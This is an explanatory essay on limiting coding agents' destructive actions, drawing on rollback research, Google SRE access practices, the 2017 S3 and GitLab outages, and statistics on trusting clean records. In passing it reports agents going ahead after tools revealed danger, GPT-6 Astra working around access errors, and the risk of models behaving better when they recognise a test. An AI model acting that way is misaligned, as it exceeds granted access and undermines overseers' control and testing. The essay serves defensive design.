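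Chen and colleagues prove that a repair can't leave the severity score worse than it started, assuming that every undo is exact and only one agent makes changes at a time. But the score doesn't cover every kind of harm. Overwriting three-year-old invoices might not trigger an alert, and STRATUS would then keep the change.

Changes to local files can now be undone with fairly little delay. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports a slowdown of 14.5%, or 1.8 seconds per operation, and *Aegis OS* (2026) restored 200 corrupted source files in about 9 milliseconds. But restoring files without the memory of running programs leaves the two inconsistent, as *DeltaBox* (2026) points out. *AgentRewind* (2026) also restores the agent's context, because otherwise the agent might continue working with a table that no longer exists.

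Effects on other companies' systems are harder to undo, and restoring an agent to an earlier point can repeat them. An agent restored to the moment before it paid an invoice may pay it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies this risk in systems that don't record which outside actions have happened. *Cordon* (2026) holds outgoing actions in an outbox until the whole task passes its checks, and discards them if the task fails. This works for an email, but not for a request whose answer the agent needs before it can continue.

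*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services label every change with the task that caused it and offer a way to reverse all of those changes. Few systems are close to this. In a survey of 435 works related to long-running agents, *Always-On Agents* (2026) found 27 with any form of rollback, and even fewer with a way to undo outside effects.

### What nobody can undo

If an agent posts customers' addresses on a public page, deleting the page doesn't undo the disclosure to people who have already read it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the message. In their catalogue of 536 agent tools, 203 change something, and they label 115 of those irreversible, judging each by its broadest use. These labels are drafts, and Sufi's AI-assisted review matched them for only 75 of 148 tools, so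 the share of irreversible tools is a rough guide at best.

Payments are a less clear case because the recipient may send the money back. Rubrik sells a "rewind" feature for agents' changes, but its head of AI told IT Brew (*how reversible is an agentic mistake*, 2026) that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo. A refund is a new action, which *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) would call compensation. It can fail and may not reverse every consequence. For example, if a mistaken payment leaves a customer unable to pay rent, returning the money a week later doesn't remove the late fee.

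An outage also leads people to make decisions that restoring the database can't undo. A traveller who finds no record of a booking may rent from a competitor, and a business may switch suppliers. To prevent harms like these, a company has to rely on limiting what the agent can do and requiring approval before it acts.

### Whether easy undo makes people careless

People who know they can reverse a mistake may take less care to avoid it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises this objection and adds that whoever runs the undo service would bear the consequences of poor supervision. Snowflake's marketing gives the objection some support, since the company predicts that the most successful companies will be those that use strong recovery protections to give their agents the most autonomy.

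Making deletions recoverable is worthwhile even if it makes people somewhat more careless. In the shop example, the soft delete cuts the cost of an accident from $92,500 to $2,000, so accidents would have to become more than 46 times as common for the shop to be worse off. People's caution may also prevent fewer accidents than it seems to, since the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands even without any promise of an undo.

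The danger is greater when developers carry habits formed on recoverable actions over to actions that can't be undone. A developer who has let an agent delete and restore test volumes for months may be just as relaxed when it asks to email every customer. The company can counter this by requiring a separate credential for actions that can't be undone, with approval each time the agent needs it. It can also investigate each restore as an accident and charge the cost to the team whose agent caused it, so the team still has a reason to prevent the next one.

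## How human operators are given access in grades, and what carries over to agents

Companies gave people the power to delete production systems long before coding agents existed, and people also make destructive mistakes. Large operators handle this risk by granting access in stages and limiting what even their best engineers can do alone. Google has published unusually detailed accounts of its methods. Its site reliability engineers (SREs) keep live services running and take turns on call to respond to failures at any hour.

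### From trainee to on-call engineer

Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes how a new engineer can earn the right to change production. The trainee works through a checklist about a service, and a mentor checks the answers to questions such as which parts the service can't run without. The trainee can start with read-only access and gain the right to make changes after completing the relevant sections of the checklist. Google's Search team calls these upgrades "powerups". Trainees also practise on invented emergencies and on spare copies of a system that colleagues have deliberately broken.

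The trainee then shadows an engineer on call. The alerting system sends the trainee a copy of each alert, at first only during business hours, while the experienced engineer handles the problem. Some teams later swap roles, so the trainee responds and the experienced engineer investigates separately without changing anything. The code-hosting site GitLab has a similar rotation. According to GitLab's *EOC Shadow and EOC Buddy Expectations*, engineers join it only after their initial training and a discussion with their manager.

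Operators who finish this training still have limited access. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, recommends classifying access by how much damage it allows. In its example, anyone in the company can read public data, but nobody has permanent access to highly sensitive data. The chapter rates "infrastructure access", which includes the ability to reduce logging or bypass normal access controls, as high risk even where the data is public. Such access is close to what administrative privilege means for an agent.

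Brett Beekley and Michael Bird work on a Google team that runs security services. Beekley and Bird (2022), in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, list four ways their team can change production, and an engineer must use the first one that works:

1. Automation makes the change without a person.
2. A person makes it through a tool that permits only certain steps.
3. A person proposes a specific command and gives a reason. If a colleague approves, the person can run that command once.
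4. In an emergency, a person bypasses these controls through "break-glass" access, named after the glass on a fire alarm.

Nobody on the team has standing access to production that they can use alone. In the year the team began enforcing this policy, its use of the third method fell by half. That figure measures how often people needed manual access, so it doesn't show whether outages became rarer.

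Engineers need break-glass access because the approval system can fail at the same time as everything else. The team uses it only if production needs an immediate change and neither the tools nor the approval system can help. A separate team then asks for the reason. Barrett and colleagues add that many Google teams review these events together, since close colleagues are most likely to notice an engineer repeatedly opening something unusual. Frequent emergency use of the same command suggests that the company needs a safer tool for it.

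NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls* (SP 800-53) contains general versions of most of these practices, including approval by two authorised people for chosen commands, an audited override for emergencies, and the removal of privileged roles that are no longer appropriate. It also covers separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive job so that nobody can abuse it alone. For example, the people who administer access controls should not also administer the audit logs, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. The catalogue's access rules apply to "users or processes acting on behalf of users", which already covers coding agents.

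A second person's approval is useful only if that person can refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting the approver refer the request to a security team afterwards.

### Keeping people away from production

Google has gone further and tried to stop people from changing production directly. Under a project called Zero Touch Prod, every change must come from automation, pass a software check, or go through audited break-glass access. For example, an engineer who wants to stop a running program sends the command to a service called Tool Proxy instead of the server. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to the right group. For a sensitive command, it also waits for approval from a member of a second group. Then it runs the command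 and returns the result. The servers reject direct connections except in emergencies.

Google estimates that its Zero Touch Prod system could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of all the outages the company evaluated. In their conference talk *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) explain that many outages start with a typo, a configuration error or a test that somebody accidentally runs against production. Their slides, hosted by USENIX, show that Google classified a sample of its incident reports and extrapolated to the rest. The slides give 13% as a share of outages "in scope", which may be a smaller group than all the outages Google evaluated. They also report that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the system.

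The percentage could be quite different for agents. Of the 72 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, 44 involved a wrong target or a missing confirmation or limit, which are the kinds of error a proxy can catch. But the two shares aren't comparable, because that collection contains only harm caused by agents, while Google's outages have many causes.

Google's Zero Touch Prod replaces people with programs that engineers have written, reviewed and tested before they run. An agent that works out its commands during an outage is more like the engineer whose direct access Google removed. By that reasoning, an agent should go through the proxy as people do, even though it is software.

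Agents could still help a company automate more of its work. Beekley and Bird's team rotates one unusual set of credentials by hand, because automating the job would save too few hours a year, only a couple, to justify an engineer's time. If an agent could draft the automation in ten minutes and an engineer could review it in twenty, the job might be worth automating. The agent would need only proposal access, and the finished program would do the same thing every time.

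### Two mistakes by trusted engineers

Two outages in early 2017 show why experienced engineers need these limits too. On 28 February, engineers at Amazon were investigating a slow billing system in S3, its file-storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an authorised team member followed an established playbook and ran a command to remove a small number of servers. One input was wrong, so the command removed too many, including some that supported the index S3 uses to find stored files. Two parts of S3 had to restart completely, and the service took more than four hours to recover. For the first two hours, Amazon couldn't update the status of individual services on its public status page because the page's controls depended on S3.

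The engineer had already met the usual conditions for a trusted operator, including authorisation and a written procedure. Amazon responded by changing the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take part of the system below its minimum capacity. These limits are meant to reduce the damage when another trusted engineer mistypes something. AWS also began checking its other tools for similar safeguards.

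GitLab had lost data four weeks earlier. Its website used a primary database and a secondary copy that could take over if the primary failed. On the evening of 31 January, heavy load stopped the copying between them. To restart it, an engineer needed to empty the secondary's data directory but emptied the primary's directory by mistake. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing, but about 300 GB had already been deleted, according to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017).

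The engineers then found that the regular backups didn't exist. The backup program had been failing because it was the wrong version for the database, and the receiving mail server had rejected its error messages. GitLab recovered most of the data because an engineer had happened to copy the database for a test about six hours earlier. Copying it back took around 18 hours. The company permanently lost the changes made since the test copy, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

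GitLab focused on better recovery and clearer labels showing which server an engineer was using, instead of blocking dangerous commands. It argued that a safer delete command would not prevent other kinds of accident, such as disk corruption. Better recovery would help just as much if an agent made the mistake. A clearer label might not, because it works only if the operator acts on it, and agents in the experiments by Wang and colleagues sometimes went ahead even after a tool had revealed the danger. Amazon's minimum-capacity check works whether a person or an agent sends the command.

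The peer review that Amazon made mandatory after the Cost Explorer outage of December 2025 also avoids relying on one person to be careful. In its statement, Amazon lists it as one of "numerous safeguards" but doesn't describe the others or explain what the reviewer sees. But peer review is less dependable than the S3 safeguard, because a colleague reading the S3 command would have needed to know how many servers each part of the system required, while the improved tool checks this itself.

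### Where an agent differs from a new colleague

Some of the steps for giving a new engineer access would also work for an agent, but others depend on facts about people.

Agents differ from human operators in accountability. Barrett and colleagues point out that second-person approval discourages malicious employees partly because they risk disciplinary action. A company can't discipline a model, but it can discipline the person who gave the agent its task or credential if the logs connect the agent's actions to that person. This gives that person a reason to set careful limits beforehand but doesn't deter the agent during the task.

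People also learn from accidents. An engineer who has wiped the wrong server will probably check the server's name more carefully next time, and some Google teams hold reading clubs where colleagues study old incident reports. A model's weights don't change after it deletes a database. The company can describe the accident in the agent's instructions, but those are only advisory. The model's developer may train a later version on similar failures, as OpenAI has done, but a customer can't count on that. A company that wants the lesson to last should build it into the tool, as Amazon did after the S3 outage, so that the change applies to every person and agent at once.

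Amazon's other change, removing servers more slowly, matters more with agents because they act so quickly. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds. Suppose an agent mistakenly asks to remove 60 servers, and the tool removes one a minute. A person alerted after five minutes can still save 55 of them. If the tool removed all 60 at once, the same alert would come too late to save any.

A second approval is less useful if both parties are likely to make the same mistake. Similarly, Google noticed that if all its engineers use similar workstations, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several, including the approver's. For very risky operations, Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest asking the engineer to confirm the request on a secured phone as well. Copies of one model also share the same faults. NIST suggests rotating approval duties among people to make collusion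 harder, but rotating them among identical copies changes nothing. A person or a fixed check is a better second approver. A different model may also help, but it could share some of the first one's weaknesses.

Planted instructions can deceive agents, but phishing emails also deceive people, and Google's controls assume that some of its engineers will fall for them. The limits that contain a deceived engineer also contain a deceived agent. Agents are still easier to attack, because an attacker can test thousands of messages on a public model before sending one, whereas an engineer who receives a strange email may report it and warn colleagues.

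| Practice | How it applies to an agent |
|---|---|
| Read-only access at first | Unchanged, with the same care over secrets in the data |
| Temporary access | Unchanged |
| Separation of duties | Unchanged: the agent can't edit its own permissions or logs |
| Testing a role's limits before use | Unchanged: a script tries forbidden actions with the agent's credential |
| Approval by a second party | Works if the approver isn't a copy of the same model |
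| Review of actions afterwards | Works, but software has to select what people read |
| Shadowing | Works as a test: engineers compare the agent's proposed commands with their own |
| Disciplinary action | Affects only the people responsible for the agent |
| More access after a good record | Applies only to the tested model and kind of task |
| Break-glass access | Should stay with people |

Break-glass access is unsuitable for agents because it relies on the user's judgement about what counts as an emergency. An agent that works around access errors, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's tests, might treat the emergency route as another way to finish an ordinary task. An audit would find this only afterwards, when data might already be lost.

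Google's advice on refusals also suits agents. If a user has few privileges, Barrett and colleagues recommend saying only that the system has denied access, because the reason could help an attacker get around the denial. A user with more privileges can receive a code that support staff use to look up the reason. An agent could pass that code to its owner and stop.

### How many clean trials a promotion needs

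A company might still want to promote an agent in the way it promotes an engineer, by giving it more access after a period without accidents. Statistics can show how much a clean record proves. Suppose an agent completes n trials without a destructive error, and its true error rate per trial is p. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

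(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = −ln(0.05), which is about 3.0, so the bound is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 40 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 8 days |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | Just over a year |
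| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 20 years |

One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 470,000 trials.

A small test can rule out only high failure rates, even if nothing goes wrong. Codex and Claude Code each ran the SaaStr reconstruction three times without deleting anything, but three clean runs rule out only error rates above 63%, at 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, the Trajectory Labs test, in which all 720 prompt injections failed, puts the injection success rate below about 1 in 240. Even if OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks had produced no severe actions, it would only have shown a rate below about 1 in 18,000.

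People earn promotion on much shorter records. A trainee who handles 50 incidents without an accident has shown an error rate below about 6%, and a rate close to 6% would be far too high for someone who can delete a database. Teams accept this partly because they can ask the trainee to explain how the system works, and they know how earlier trainees turned out. They also keep the other limits in place after the promotion, so they don't have to rely on a very low error rate.

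The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of the agent's future work. If errors depend mostly on the scenario, as Wang and colleagues found, a developer who runs 300 scenarios a thousand times each may have evidence closer to 300 independent trials than 300,000. That would show only an error rate below 1 in 100. Running a hundred copies of the agent at once has the same weakness if they all do similar work. Ordinary tasks, however many the agent completes, also don't show how it will respond to an attacker who is looking for a message that works.

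The record may also stop being relevant when the model changes. According to Google's *Testing for Reliability*, past data can support strong predictions about a system only under certain conditions, such as when the system hasn't changed at all. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July. An agent that took 40 actions a day between those releases would have completed about 3,600, enough to show an error rate below 1 in 1,200. New tools or instructions can weaken the record too.

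Agents are easier to retest than people. A company can save its test scenarios and run thousands of them on a new model overnight, which it couldn't do with an engineer. But the scenarios still have to resemble the work, and the model mustn't behave better because it recognises a test.

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the cost of an error. Suppose an agent updates delivery notes for a shop, where each correct update saves $1 and each wrong one costs $50 to find and undo. The agent is worth using if it makes fewer than one error in 50 updates. Showing this would take 150 clean trials, which the shop could collect in four days. In the earlier example of an agent that could delete a $5 million database while restoring a payment service, the limit was one error in 5,000 uses. Showing that would take 15,000 clean trials, and if the disk filled up twenty times a year, collecting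 them from real incidents would take 750 years.

Some losses are too serious for this approach. In an article published by USENIX, Google engineers write that their products now have "losses that must never occur". They call this an error budget of zero. No finite record can prove an error rate of zero, so for these losses a company has to rely on limits that prevent them even if the agent makes an error.

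### What autonomy levels measure

Agents can also be graded by how independently they work. Jha and colleagues describe six levels, L0 to L5, based on which steps a person still approves. These levels don't measure an agent's privileges. An agent that works overnight at L4 with read-only access can't delete anything, while an L3 agent with an administrator's credential could ruin a company after one careless approval. A company that raises an agent's autonomy level therefore needs to decide separately whether to give it more privileges.

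Neither measure shows what several agents could do together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege misses this because reviewers usually check one identity's permissions at a time. An agent may have no access to sensitive data but be able to approve another agent's access, or write text that another agent will follow. Parisel calculates an agent's "effective autonomy", which includes the actions of every agent it could influence, and does not use a ladder of levels.

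The calculation arranges the company's resources in a tree, like an organisation chart. The distance between two resources is:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both, with the whole company at depth 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and increases with the sensitivity of the data. If one agent can write something that another reads, the model compares everything the first can write with everything the second can read, and takes the largest distance. The first agent counts as influencing the second if that distance reaches a threshold the company chooses. If two agents can message each other directly, the model treats each as able to influence the other and compares all their actions.

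Suppose a support agent writes bug reports to a queue. A database agent in another department reads the queue and can read and delete the customer table. The departments have only the whole company in common, so D is 0. If F is 1.5, the distance between the queue and the customer table is 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the support agent's effective autonomy includes deleting customer records, even though it has no database credential. A reviewer can then require approval for deletions that begin with a bug report.

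If the queue and the table belonged to the same department, D would be 1 and the distance about 0.19, below the threshold. The model would then show no influence, although a malicious bug report could do just as much damage. Parisel states that the distance measures how far apart resources are in the organisation, not how severe an operation is, so reading a table and deleting it count the same. The theory can help reviewers find connections between agents that they might otherwise miss, but a company would still need privilege levels to decide which connections are dangerous. Parisel demonstrates the theory on an illustrative company, so it is unclear how well it would work in a real one.

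### How users extend an agent's autonomy

Many people give agents more freedom without any formal scheme. Anthropic studied millions of interactions in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, the study found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically about 20% of the time, while users with about 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

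Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Its researchers argue that rules requiring approval for every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The data fit that interpretation, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with agents from the start. The higher interruption rate also doesn't show that users stepped in before any harm.

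Watching the agent and interrupting it makes sense when it edits code on a laptop, since the user can usually reverse a bad edit. This offers much less protection in production, where an API call can finish before anyone reads it. The 99.9th percentile of turn length also rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

Users may also overestimate how much their experience proves. Someone who has run 750 sessions without a serious accident can conclude, at best, that serious accidents happen in fewer than about 1 in 250 sessions. Much of that experience may come from older models and from work that never touched production. The user who decides how much freedom to give the agent also benefits directly from fewer interruptions. An SRE on Beekley and Bird's team who wants to run an unusual command has to persuade a colleague, but a Claude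 Code user can often extend the agent's freedom by changing a setting.
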